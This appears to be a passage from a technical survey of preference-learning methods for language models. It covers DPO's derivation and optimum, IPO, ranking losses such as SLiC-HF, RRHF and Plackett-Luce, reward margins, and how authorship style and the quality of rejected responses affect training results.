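In at least one setting, a predictor that knows only which systems wrote two responses can predict the preference between them almost as well as a fine-tuned judge that reads them. *Style over Substance* (2026) examines preferences between descriptions of emotions from seven systems. The predictor scored 65.5 and the judge 66.5, while a predictor that knew only the descriptions' lengths scored 56.1. The system could be identified from a description's wording 99.5 per cent of the time, so the judge could have used the same shortcut. The result does not prove that it did, and some systems may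 simply write better descriptions.

Style can still reveal the label when a judge picks the chosen response. Lambert notes that GPT-4 tends to prefer text that resembles its own, so the chosen responses in many datasets are more likely to come from an OpenAI model or one that writes like it. Single phrases can also reveal the label. In one set of mathematics responses that *UNMASK* (2026) analyses, 86 per cent of those containing "let me help you solve this step by step" were chosen responses.

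Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a possibly serious consequence in *More is Less*, for which they trained six models to resist harmful requests. In one dataset, every chosen response came from GPT-4o and every rejected one from the model being trained. A linear classifier could separate the two almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps. Llama-3.1-8B trained on this dataset gave fully harmful answers to 56 per cent of test attacks, compared with 16 per cent when both responses came from the model itself and a reward model chose the preferred one. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed with any of the datasets.

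The researchers conclude that the first model learned style instead of safety, but they used the reward model to check only the self-written pairs. Nobody checked that GPT-4o's answer was the safer one in each of the other pairs. When a reward model picked winners from a pool of several models' answers, Llama-3.1-8B's figure was between 26 and 30 per cent. Checking the labels may therefore explain most of the gap, and authorship some of the rest. In a related dataset, matching the responses' lengths, cleaning up their format or matching their relevance to the prompt brought no real improvement, so any shortcut the model was using was not an obvious one.

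*TOUMAII* offers a clearer case of a model learning an unintended difference. All of its chosen responses are tool calls, and many rejected responses are not. Training on it, with equal parts DPO and fine-tuning, raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on realistic tool calls from 76.5 to 77.6 per cent. But the model's score for recognising when none of the available tools was suitable fell from 76.0 to an average of 67.5, compared with 77.0 after training on another tool-calling dataset. Pötzsch and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of examples in which the model should not call a tool. The model seems to have learned that declining to call one is a mistake in general.

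Careful design can weaken such cues. Petukhova and Kochmar's full dataset contains Claude's writing on both sides, because Claude wrote improved responses that were chosen and degraded ones that were rejected. In *Aligning with Lived Experience* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 wrote both the chosen and rejected replies to people seeking mental-health support. The chosen replies summarise helpful comments from Reddit, and the rejected ones commit one of eleven named failings, such as dismissing the person's feelings. Authorship therefore doesn't reveal which reply was chosen, although the eleven failings may still have recognisable patterns. In the expert-written data, a language model lightly edited the answers and translated them between English and Arabic, which may have blurred the experts' style.

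Paraphrasing can test whether a reward model prefers a response for its content or its wording. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reworded the responses in its benchmark and found that reward models still preferred the chosen ones. Rewording removes most traces of an author's phrasing, so a preference that survives it probably depends on content. This test would not detect a model that had learned to look for the typical content of injected errors.

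### Artificial errors compared with natural ones

Artificial errors could also fail to prepare a model for the mistakes it actually makes. The few direct comparisons with natural errors have conflicting results.

*OS-Oracle* (2025) favours artificial errors. The researchers trained models to judge whether an action in a graphical interface, such as a click, was correct. They paired the same number of correct actions with either 50,000 artificial errors or 50,000 actions that GPT had marked as wrong. The artificial errors gave clearly better results, and the model trained on the GPT-marked actions did worse than the untrained baseline. The researchers attribute this to GPT having marked many correct actions as wrong. Chandra and colleagues had a similar problem when they first tried building rejected replies from downvoted comments, as they found that votes often reflected engagement rather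 than relevance. Both cases suggest that artificial errors are labelled more reliably, because whoever damages a response knows that it is damaged.

Petukhova and Kochmar found almost no difference in accuracy between reward models trained on their edited pairs and those trained on pairs of existing replies, which they had ranked with a weighted formula. Tested on 414 human judgements, both kinds of data gave an accuracy of 0.68 to 0.69 across three base models. The two versions of the smallest model had only about 30 per cent of their errors in common, so they had learned different things from the two kinds of data. Adding one type of improvement to the existing replies raised the smallest model's accuracy to 0.74, ahead of larger general-purpose reward models. That gain is uncertain because the researchers tried many combinations on the same test set, and the best ones did little or nothing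 for the two larger models. A Sonnet model had also written some of the test replies, so the reward model may partly have learned to favour Claude's style.

Natural data did better in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), a study of a small model trained on conversations between children and their carers. The chosen response was either something a child had really said or something a language model had written for the purpose. DPO separated the artificial responses from the rejected ones more sharply than it did the natural responses. But the artificial responses improved the model's ability to pick out real replies by only about 0.5 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for the natural ones. The sharper contrast was evidently easier to learn but less useful, much as Gutmann and Hyvärinen's advice about noise would suggest.

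Making errors realistic may not be enough either. Outside preference learning, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) inserted mistakes into worked multiplications to try to teach models to correct their own. The inserted mistakes covered nearly all of those found in 100 of a model's faulty solutions, but the models still failed to learn self-correction.

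None of these experiments isolates the effect of realism. Doing so would require comparing natural and artificial errors of equal severity, with equally reliable labels, on the same prompts and chosen responses. The frequency of each error also matters. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) built 20,000 faulty reasoning steps from logical rules and had to limit some errors by hand because its templates produced them too often.

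Adding pairs with known defects has often achieved little when researchers had already fine-tuned the model on good responses. Chandra and colleagues measured how much of a model's advice matched the advice in the chosen replies. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.30 to 0.47 for one model and from 0.32 to 0.50 for another. DPO then raised the first score to 0.48 and left the second at 0.50. In the expert-written data, the assessors preferred the model trained with the extra pairs in 28.0 per cent of judgements and the model trained without them in 20.9 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those pairs used only prompts already covered in fine-tuning and made up less than 3 per cent of the preference data.

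Hossain and Karmaker's results fit less well with the argument for small differences. DPO without prior fine-tuning improved most of the scores for finding shared or unique information, but for finding conflicts, three of the four models scored lower than with prompting alone. An 8-billion-parameter model fell from 22.7 to 18.6, while fine-tuning on correct lists brought the same model to 50.8. Hossain and Karmaker suggest that a pair of long lists differing in only a few items gives too weak a signal about those items. The model can learn exactly what was wrong from a small difference only if the loss gives that difference enough weight, and DPO scores each list as a whole.

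## What DPO assumes about the rejected response

The DPO loss has no term for how the rejected response was produced. Any assumptions about that response therefore come from how Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from rewards and from the data trainers use.

### From rewards to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the classic pipeline's penalised score, the reward minus beta times the log-ratio of policy to reference model. For each prompt, exactly one policy maximises the average of this score over the responses it writes:

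```
π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) * e^( r(x, y) / beta ) / Z(x)
```

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) * e^(r(x, y) / beta) over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. We can check that π* is the best policy by solving its formula for r and substituting the result into the average. The average becomes beta * log Z(x) minus beta times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and π*. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the average is highest when π equals π*.

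The best policy therefore multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. At a beta of 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by e^10, or about 22,000.

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every text the model could write. But solving for the reward gives

```
r(x, y) = beta * log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + beta * log Z(x)
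```

and the last term is the same for both responses to a prompt. It cancels in the difference of their rewards, which is all that the Bradley-Terry model uses. Putting the policy being trained in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

```
g    = log( π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) )
     - log( π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) )

loss = -log( 1 / (1 + e^(-beta * g)) )
```

The gap g measures how much training has raised the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model.

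### What one update does

Each training step moves the policy's parameters in the direction

```
beta * w * [ gradient of log π(chosen|x) - gradient of log π(rejected|x) ]

w = 1 / (1 + e^(beta * g))
```

The first gradient points towards parameters that make the chosen response more likely. The second does the same for the rejected response, but it is subtracted, so the update pushes that response's probability down. The weight w is the probability, under the policy's implied rewards, of ranking the rejected response above the chosen one. It starts at 0.5, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model and g is zero, and shrinks as the policy learns the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

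At a beta of 0.1, w falls to 0.1 only when the policy has shifted the odds between the two responses by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. For long texts, this requires only a modest change per token. If the shift came entirely from raising the probability of a 200-token chosen response, each token would need to become about 12 per cent more likely on average.

The loss depends on the two responses only through g. Suppose the reference model gives summaries A and D of the clinic report a probability of 1 in 1,000 each. One policy raises A to 2 in 1,000 and lowers D to 0.5 in 1,000. Another lowers A to 0.2 in 1,000 and D to 0.05 in 1,000. A is four times as likely as D under both policies, so the loss is the same, although the second policy has made the chosen response five times less likely than it was. (How often this happens, and where the missing probability goes, is a subject of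 its own.)

The penalised objective has a single best policy, but DPO's derivation recovers it only if comparisons cover every response the reference model could give. A dataset usually has one pair per prompt, which leaves the probabilities of all other responses free to vary.

### A split verdict and a unanimous one

Suppose that 60 per cent of judges prefer A to D, and that the dataset contains many of their verdicts. Let p be the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to A beating D. A verdict for A pushes the policy towards A with weight 1 − p, and a verdict for D pushes it the other way with weight p. The net push towards A is

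```
0.6 * (1 - p) - 0.4 * p = 0.6 - p
```

Training therefore stops pushing once p reaches 0.6. D loses most of its comparisons, but DPO would raise its probability if the policy had come to underrate it. Pan and colleagues prove a general version of this: a response becomes likelier if it wins more often in the data than the current policy predicts, and less likely if it wins less often. (Their proof treats each response's probability as separately adjustable, which is a simplification, since all responses share a network's parameters.)

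When p is 0.6, the odds of A beating D are 1.5, so beta * g is the logarithm of 1.5. If A and D are equally likely under the reference model and beta is 0.1, then

```
π(A) / π(D) = 1.5^(1/0.1) = 1.5^10 = 57.7
```

The policy's implied rewards match the judges' preferences exactly, yet it makes A about 58 times as likely as D. Choosing between only these two summaries, it would produce D less than 2 per cent of the time, although 40 per cent of judges prefer it. The classic pipeline has the same optimum at the same beta, so the penalised objective causes this, not DPO's shortcut. With a beta of 1, A would be only 1.5 times as likely. With a beta of 0.01, which some researchers use, the ratio would be about 4 × 10^17.

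If every judge prefers A to B, the summary with the wrong waiting time, the net push is 1 − p. This stays positive however large the gap becomes, so the ratio has no finite optimum. That is harmless for B, since nobody wants the wrong waiting time. But most datasets contain only one verdict per pair. If that verdict favours A over D, the loss is the same as if all judges had agreed, so training keeps widening the gap between A and D as it does between A and B.

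Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that a few verdicts can easily be unanimous even when people disagree. For example, if 80 per cent of people prefer one response, three judges will all choose it about half the time. DPO's best policy then gives the other response a probability of zero, however large beta is, so the penalty for leaving the reference model has no effect. They add that responses that never win in the data are much more common than responses that beat all others, because a small dataset samples only a few of the possible responses.

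Their alternative is Identity Preference Optimization, or IPO. It replaces the reward, which can grow without limit, with the probability of beating a typical response, which cannot exceed 1. The loss for a pair becomes

```
loss = ( g - 1 / (2 * tau) )^2
```

Tau sets the strength of the penalty, as beta does in DPO. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the two responses, so it rises if the policy separates them further. The table shows the ratio of A's probability to its rival's at the optimum, if the two start equally likely and tau and beta are both 0.1.

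| Judges who prefer A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 |
| 80% | About 1 million | 20 |
| 100% | No finite optimum | 148 |

IPO's rewards are on a different scale, so the same setting does not mean the same strength. The important difference is in the last row, where IPO's target is finite even for a unanimous verdict. A larger tau brings that target closer to the reference model.

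IPO limits the harm from mistaking a genuine alternative for a degraded copy, but does not help distinguish the two. Given one verdict on each pair, it aims to make A 148 times as likely as B and 148 times as likely as D. The fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a pair can reach zero IPO loss while the rejected response is still more likely than the chosen one. At a tau of 0.1, this happens whenever the reference model makes the rejected response more than 148 times as likely as the chosen one, which is an ordinary difference between two long texts. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio of the two responses, not how far each drifts from the reference model.

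Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested their claims on toy problems with three or four options and left language models to later work. In the toy problem with a clear ranking, DPO always ended up choosing only the top option, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. DPO's problem is milder in real training, which usually stops after one or a few passes through the data, long before any ratio becomes infinite. A network also generalizes across similar pairs, so sincere verdicts for costs-first summaries elsewhere in the data can partly offset D's loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the classic pipeline is also partly protected, because trainers do not fit the reward model closely enough for its rewards to become extreme.

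### Rejected responses as a background distribution

Pan and colleagues also describe DPO's optimum without assuming that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. Let π_chosen(y|x) be the probability that a chosen response for prompt x is y, and π_rejected(y|x) the same for rejected responses. They prove that, if the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from these distributions, the best policy under the DPO loss is

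```
π_DPO(y|x)  ∝  π_ref(y|x) * ( π_chosen(y|x) / π_rejected(y|x) )^(1/beta)
```

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a matching result for reward models, and the reasoning is short. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to two responses y and y' means matching the odds that the dataset contains them in one order and not the other. With independent draws, these odds are

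```
 P(y chosen, y' rejected)       π_chosen(y) * π_rejected(y')
--------------------------  =  ------------------------------
 P(y' chosen, y rejected)       π_chosen(y') * π_rejected(y)
```

The right-hand side is the ratio π_chosen / π_rejected for y, divided by the same ratio for y'. Bradley-Terry odds have the same form, with e^r in place of the ratio. The reward is therefore log(π_chosen / π_rejected), apart from a constant, and substituting it into the formula for π* gives Pan and colleagues' result.

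In this account, the rejected responses serve as a baseline for the chosen ones. A response that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1, so its rejections do not count against it. A response that is more common among the rejected loses probability, whatever the reason. Suppose chatty summaries are each 1.5 times as likely to appear among the rejected responses as among the chosen ones, only because the weaker of two models happens to write that way. At a beta of 0.1, DPO's optimum divides their weight by 58, before rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. A response with a factual error and the same ratio gets the same reduction.

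The theorem applies well when two models answer the same prompt separately and the same model always supplies the chosen response. Olmo 3's unfiltered Qwen pairs are an example. Pukdee and colleagues likewise note that data builders can ensure independence by using separate "good" and "bad" generators.

Pairs that a judge has sorted do not meet the condition, even if the two responses started as independent samples. In the 60 to 40 case, A makes up 60 per cent of the chosen responses and 40 per cent of the rejected ones, and D the reverse. The ratio of chosen to rejected is 1.5 for A and 0.67 for D, so the formula predicts that A becomes 2.25^10, or about 3,300, times as likely as D, when the correct figure is 58. The formula goes wrong because choosing A in this dataset always means rejecting D. Independent draws would also produce pairs of A with A and D with D, and a different ratio of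 A-over-D to D-over-A pairs. Pukdee and colleagues prove that for any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model, some distribution with independent chosen and rejected responses would lead to the same rewards, but its proportions may differ from those of the actual dataset.

The condition fails more severely when one response in a pair is an edit of the other. Suppose an editor spoils A by changing "12 days" to "21 days", and spoils D in the same way. The dataset then contains A over spoiled A and D over spoiled D, but never A over spoiled D or D over spoiled A. Independent draws would supply those crossed pairs, which would link A and D through shared opponents. Without them, the loss sets no target for A relative to D, but the formula would still derive one from how often each text appears. The preference within each edited pair also never varies, so neither pair's gap has a finite optimum.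 The theorem therefore does not describe pipelines such as CLAIR or SeaPO, where the model's treatment of unpaired responses depends on how its network generalises from the edits.

### How much the quality of the rejected response matters

Pan and colleagues use their formula to argue that the chosen responses matter more than the rejected ones. They note that two rejected distributions can differ greatly where chosen responses are rare and still lead to similar policies, because the ratio of chosen to rejected probability is close to zero either way. This holds as long as rejected responses are common in those regions. If a text is rare in both distributions, the ratio can take any value, and raising it to the tenth power can make a small imbalance important.

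Their experiments support the claim for one benchmark in particular. They trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT, the fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 before preference training, with a beta of 0.1. They used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, each with five responses from various models. They sorted the responses into five tiers, from best to worst, using scores from a reward model. AlpacaEval here means the version that corrects for length, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

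| Chosen (average score) | Rejected (average score) | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (−0.93) | Worst (−8.54) | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best (−0.93) | Low (−4.90) | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| Best (−0.93) | Medium (−4.18) | 34.2 | 59.4 |
| Best (−0.93) | High (−3.22) | 33.6 | 58.7 |
| High (−3.22) | Worst (−8.54) | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Medium (−4.18) | Worst (−8.54) | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| Low (−4.90) | Worst (−8.54) | 25.8 | 56.1 |
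| Best, fine-tuning only | None | 35.8 | 57.1 |
| No further training | None | 12.7 | 46.8 |

With the best response fixed as the chosen one, the AlpacaEval score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 as the rejected response changed. With the worst response fixed as the rejected one, better chosen responses raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. The average score of the rejected responses varied by 5.3 points in the first comparison, and the average score of the chosen responses varied by 4.0 in the second, so a narrower range of quality does not explain why changing the rejected response had less effect.

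In the second comparison, however, the gap between the two responses widened as the chosen one improved, so Pan and colleagues ran more experiments. With the gap held at about 3.5 points, improving the chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval score from 24.3 to 33.0. With the chosen responses held fixed, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points raised the score by 1.4, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 in another dataset raised it by 0.8.

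They also tried a version of DPO that kept the best responses as the chosen ones and sampled each rejected response from the current policy during training. In theory, this should be almost the same as fine-tuning on the chosen responses. DPO pushes down the policy's own samples in proportion to how often the policy writes them, and on average these pushes cancel out. When beta is small, this leaves the upward push on the chosen responses and a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model. In practice, this version scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and plain fine-tuning scored 35.8. On the smaller Open Assistant dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

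Fine-tuning on the best responses thus achieved nearly all of the AlpacaEval gain without any rejected responses. Rejected responses mattered more on the other benchmarks. Ordinary DPO with the worst responses as the rejected ones beat fine-tuning by 5.1 points on TruthfulQA, 3.3 on a test of following instructions and 3.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

### When the chosen response is weak

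Geng and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion with the same starting model. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a pair can improve a model even if neither response is better than what the model already writes, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one in some useful way. Their success with pairs from two small models supports this. In another experiment, they removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Fine-tuning the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Using DPO on the same pairs instead raised it to 64.5.

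A smaller experiment used no chosen responses above the model's own level. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was trained with DPO to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter version, and its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning it on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. These changes are small, but whether DPO raised or lowered the average depended on which model's answers were labeled as chosen.

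Pan and colleagues' formula is compatible with this. Suppose that 60 per cent of chosen answers and 40 per cent of rejected ones are correct, and that the reference model is correct 70 per cent of the time. If nothing else distinguishes the answers, even a beta of 1 takes the best policy to 84 per cent, which is better than the chosen answers and the reference model. The quality of the chosen responses is a ceiling only in special cases, such as when beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model. The optimum is then exactly the chosen distribution. (A real network cannot simply turn up "correctness", so the 84 per cent illustrates the formula and is not a forecast.)

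Geng and colleagues give a proof for a much simpler learner, a logistic regression that imitates one weak teacher and moves away from a weaker one. Each teacher's parameters are partly aligned with the truth and partly wrong. Subtracting the weaker teacher's parameters from the stronger one's leaves a direction that points partly towards the truth, because the stronger teacher is better aligned. When there are many parameters, the remaining errors are mostly unrelated to the learner's own, so they do little harm if training stops in time.

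They then varied both the chosen and the rejected responses, using 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average difference in rating up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered while they were much worse than the starting model's own, but improvements beyond that level brought little. Two of the datasets, which paired chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, left the Tülu model worse than before. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was making the model less likely to produce responses much better than any it could write itself.

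### When the rejected response is too bad

A third line of work varies which of a model's own samples becomes the rejected response. A common method pairs the highest-scoring sample with the lowest-scoring one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used this method but increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200, which should give better chosen responses and worse rejected ones. The AlpacaEval scores of their four models fluctuated or fell.

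They then sorted each prompt's 200 samples by how many standard deviations their rewards lay from the mean, and trained each model on 21 combinations of chosen and rejected positions. The rejected response usually worked best at two standard deviations below the mean rather than at the minimum. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing that rejected response with a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean gave a score of 48.2, about 3 points better than the common recipe. With the same chosen position, moving the rejected response to one standard deviation above the mean lowered the score to 34.6.

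The lowest-scoring samples also produced the lowest training loss, and Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. DPO's weight, w, suggests another reason. If the worst of 200 samples is obviously broken, the policy soon learns to separate it from the chosen response, w shrinks, and the pair has little further effect on training. Their remedy is to take the rejected response from only five samples and the chosen one from as many as possible.

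### Reconciling the results

Most of the disagreement disappears if widening the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses helps only up to a threshold. Xiao and colleagues' 13.6-point drop came from a rejected response almost as good as the chosen one. Pan and colleagues' main comparison had no such pairs, since even its "high" tier averaged 2.3 points below the best responses, so they saw mainly the range where performance had levelled off. Geng and colleagues observed both the rise and the plateau. The evidence that very bad rejected responses do harm is more limited. It comes from the extreme end of 200 samples, while in Pan and colleagues' data, using the worst of five responses as the rejected one gave the best AlpacaEval score.

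How much the chosen responses matter depends on what the model can already do. If they are better than the model's own responses, imitating them accounts for much of the gain, and fine-tuning on them works nearly as well as DPO. If they are worse, imitating them does harm, and only the contrast with the rejected response can help. Pan and colleagues' lower tiers may have been worse than the Tülu model's own answers, but they do not report a score for those answers. The choice of benchmark also matters. Raising the chosen responses from low to best quality improved Pan and colleagues' AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points but their scores for school mathematics and instruction-following by only about 1, whereas Geng and colleagues judged their datasets on an average of 11 benchmarks.

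All of these experiments represent quality as a number, which comes from a reward model, GPT-4o or the size of the model that wrote the response. None of them recorded what kind of response was rejected. A reward model could give the same low score to a summary with a false figure and to an accurate paragraph written for a user who wanted bullets, which would put both in the same tier.

Two results suggest that such differences could matter. When Pan and colleagues replaced a tenth of their data with pairs that included the Tülu model's own samples, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. This gain was larger than any they got from changing the rejected tier, even though the reported average scores of chosen and rejected responses stayed the same. In *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025) kept only pairs in which the reference model gave the two responses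 very different probabilities per token, whichever response it favoured. Training on these pairs, 31 per cent of UltraFeedback, raised a Llama model's score on MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 out of 10, from 7.4 to 7.8. The pairs they kept had larger differences in quality on average. But this filter would probably discard both the pair of A and B, whose texts differ by one number, and the pair of A and D, so it does not separate defects from alternatives either.

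A direct test would compare two datasets with the same chosen responses and scores, one with degraded copies as the rejected responses and the other with genuine alternatives. It would also need prompts for which the alternatives are right, because a model that could no longer write a paragraph like summary C could still score well on a benchmark where no prompt requires one.

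## Ranking losses, margins and ties

DPO's loss follows from a theory about rewards, but trainers can also order a model's responses directly. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, apply to whole responses the kind of loss that Collobert and Weston used to score real text above corrupted text:

```
loss = max(0, δ - log π(chosen|x) + log π(rejected|x))
       - λ * log π(target|x)
```

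The first term is a hinge loss with margin δ. The second term, weighted by λ, is a fine-tuning loss on a good response. It keeps the model close to its starting point without a reference model.

Zhao and colleagues set the margin to 1. The hinge term falls to zero once the chosen response is e (about 2.7) times as likely as the rejected one, and it then stops pushing the two apart. But the margin, like IPO's target, is the same for every pair. For summaries A and D of the clinic report, the push can stop while D is still 37 per cent as likely as A, which keeps D available. It can stop at the same point for A and B, and a model choosing between only those two would then give the false waiting time 27 per cent of the time.

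The rejected responses did contribute something that imitation did not. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, human raters saw four summaries of each post and picked SLiC-HF's as the best 73 per cent of the time. They picked the one from a model fine-tuned on the best of its own samples 5 per cent of the time. (SLiC-HF's summaries were also about a third longer.)

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so this loss favours short responses. If two responses average −1 per token, a chosen response of 40 tokens and a rejected one of 20 produce a hinge loss of 21. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, avoid this by using the average per token:

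```
score(y)     = log π(y|x) / (number of tokens in y)
ranking loss = sum over pairs of max(0, score(worse) - score(better))
```

This loss has no margin, so it is zero once the order is right, however small the difference in score. Yuan and colleagues dropped a margin that grew with the difference in rank, because results were good without it and tuning it took time. They also fine-tune on the best response in each list. Once the order is right, the ranking term has no effect on D, and the fine-tuning term never trains the model to write D. In a human evaluation, RRHF won 27 comparisons against PPO, lost 25 and tied 48.

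### A probability for a whole ranking

The Plackett-Luce model gives a probability to a complete ranking. In the model, a judge ranks responses from best to worst, choosing each one from those remaining with probability proportional to e^reward. With two responses, it is the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose a judge ranks the clinic summaries A, D, C, B, and their rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0:

```
A first of four:   e^3 / (e^3 + e^2 + e^1 + e^0) = 0.644
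D first of three:  e^2 / (e^2 + e^1 + e^0)       = 0.665
C first of two:    e^1 / (e^1 + e^0)             = 0.731

P(A, D, C, B) = 0.644 * 0.665 * 0.731 = 0.313
```

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, or 1.16. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of DPO for ranked lists by putting the policy's implied rewards into the same formula.

D differs from A in emphasis, while B contains a false figure that C does not. The model treats each difference as a drop of one point, so it gives A the same 73 per cent chance of beating D as it gives C of beating B. With many judges, the gaps could differ in size, because few informed people would prefer B to C. But both gaps would still be measured on the same scale, and the loss would not distinguish the matter of taste from the error.

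A list gives D more credit than a pair does. At the start of training, when all the implied rewards are zero, this ranking pushes the four log-probabilities with weights of +0.75 for A, +0.42 for D, −0.08 for C and −1.08 for B. In a single pair with A, D would only be pushed down. However, the credit depends on D's rank, and a judge who cared more about emphasis than accuracy could put D last, which would make its weight negative.

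### What a ranking assumes

A complete order is plausible for degraded copies, since a summary with one wrong figure is better than one with two. It fails for a reader who wants both of A's facts and doesn't mind which comes first, because the ranking must still put A or D on top. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) name ties, inconsistent judges and cycles as difficulties for ranked data. In their experiments, they scored five responses per prompt with a reward model and kept only rankings whose neighbouring scores were well separated. Their method beat the Plackett-Luce version of DPO on this data, but the filter had removed most of the cases in which a complete order is doubtful.

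*Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (Ma, Yi and colleagues, 2020) relaxes the assumption by allowing ordered groups with no ranking inside a group. If A and D share the top group, the probability of the data is the sum of the probabilities of the rankings A, D, C, B and D, A, C, B, which is 0.313 + 0.146 = 0.459. The loss then no longer favours A over D. *STAIF* (2026) ranks only the top response and leaves the others unordered, which is worse for D because the loss pushes D and B down equally hard at the start of training.

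A single reward scale can rank responses that differ only in how degraded they are. But if half of all readers strongly prefer A to D and the other half strongly prefer D to A, the best single scale gives A and D equal rewards, just as it would if every reader were indifferent. A single scale also rules out cycles, in which A beats D, D beats C and C beats A. Both *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) list the absence of cycles among the assumptions that real preferences violate. *MoPLEx* (2026) fits a mixture of several Plackett-Luce models, so one component can rank A first and another can rank D first, while both rank B last.

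Under Plackett-Luce, the odds of choosing A over D are the same whatever else is on the list. This assumption is reasonable if the added responses are degraded copies, because adding one takes first choices from neither A nor D. It fails when the added responses resemble one of the alternatives.

For example, suppose readers are evenly split between A and D, and then A2, which is A with a few words changed, is added to the list. Readers who want costs first still choose D, and the rest split evenly between A and A2. D then gets half of the first choices and A gets a quarter, so D's estimated strength is twice A's. Full rankings cause the opposite error, because half of the readers rank D last. The table shows the best-fitting odds, and the resulting policy if beta is 0.1 and the reference model makes A and D equally likely.

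| What the readers report | Estimated odds of D beating A | D's probability divided by A's |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between A and D | 1 | 1 |
| A first choice among A, A2 and D | 2 | 1,024 |
| A full ranking of A, A2 and D | 0.78 | 0.08 |

The readers have the same tastes in every row. Whether the policy nearly stops producing A or nearly stops producing D depends on the format of the question and on whether the list includes a near-duplicate. Lists that contain several samples from one model could easily include near-duplicates.

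### Strength of preference

Like pairs, rankings leave out how much better one response is than the next. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes a simple way to include this. Annotators rated each preference on a four-point scale, and the reward model's loss subtracted a margin m that depended on the rating:

```
loss = -log( 1 / (1 + e^-(r(chosen) - r(rejected) - m)) )
```

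In the stronger version, the margin m was 3 if the chosen response was "significantly better", 2 or 1 for the ratings in between, and 0 if it was "negligibly better" or the annotator was unsure. With a margin of 3, a reward gap of 3 produces the same loss as a gap of 0 without a margin.

Adding a margin raised accuracy on helpfulness pairs only slightly, from 62.5 per cent to 63.0 with margins of up to 1 and 62.9 with margins of up to 3. The larger margins raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1 to 80.7 per cent and lowered it on the closest ones from 54.5 to 54.3. They also split the reward scores into a high and a low cluster, which the report flags as a possible problem for reinforcement learning. This split may also be a problem for genuine alternatives, since good responses that narrowly lose should score somewhere in between.

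Asking judges how strongly they prefer A would probably help distinguish B from D, because most judges would mind B's false figure more than D's change of order. But the strength of a preference doesn't reliably show what kind of response was rejected. Someone who asked for bullets may strongly prefer A to the paragraph C, which would suit a different request. A hurried judge may find A only slightly better than B, despite B's false figure.

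Explicit ratings take extra work, so Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, infer strength from signals such as how quickly an annotator answered or how many annotators agreed. The method has three steps:

1. Group comparisons for which the signal should mean the same thing, such as those by one annotator.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest.
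3. Fit a Plackett-Luce model to that ranking, using the reward gap of each comparison as its score. An extra item with a fixed score of zero goes last, so every chosen response should have a positive gap.

The method therefore ranks comparisons rather than responses. It uses only the order of the signals, so a slow annotator's times never have to match a fast one's. When a group contains a single comparison, the loss is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss.

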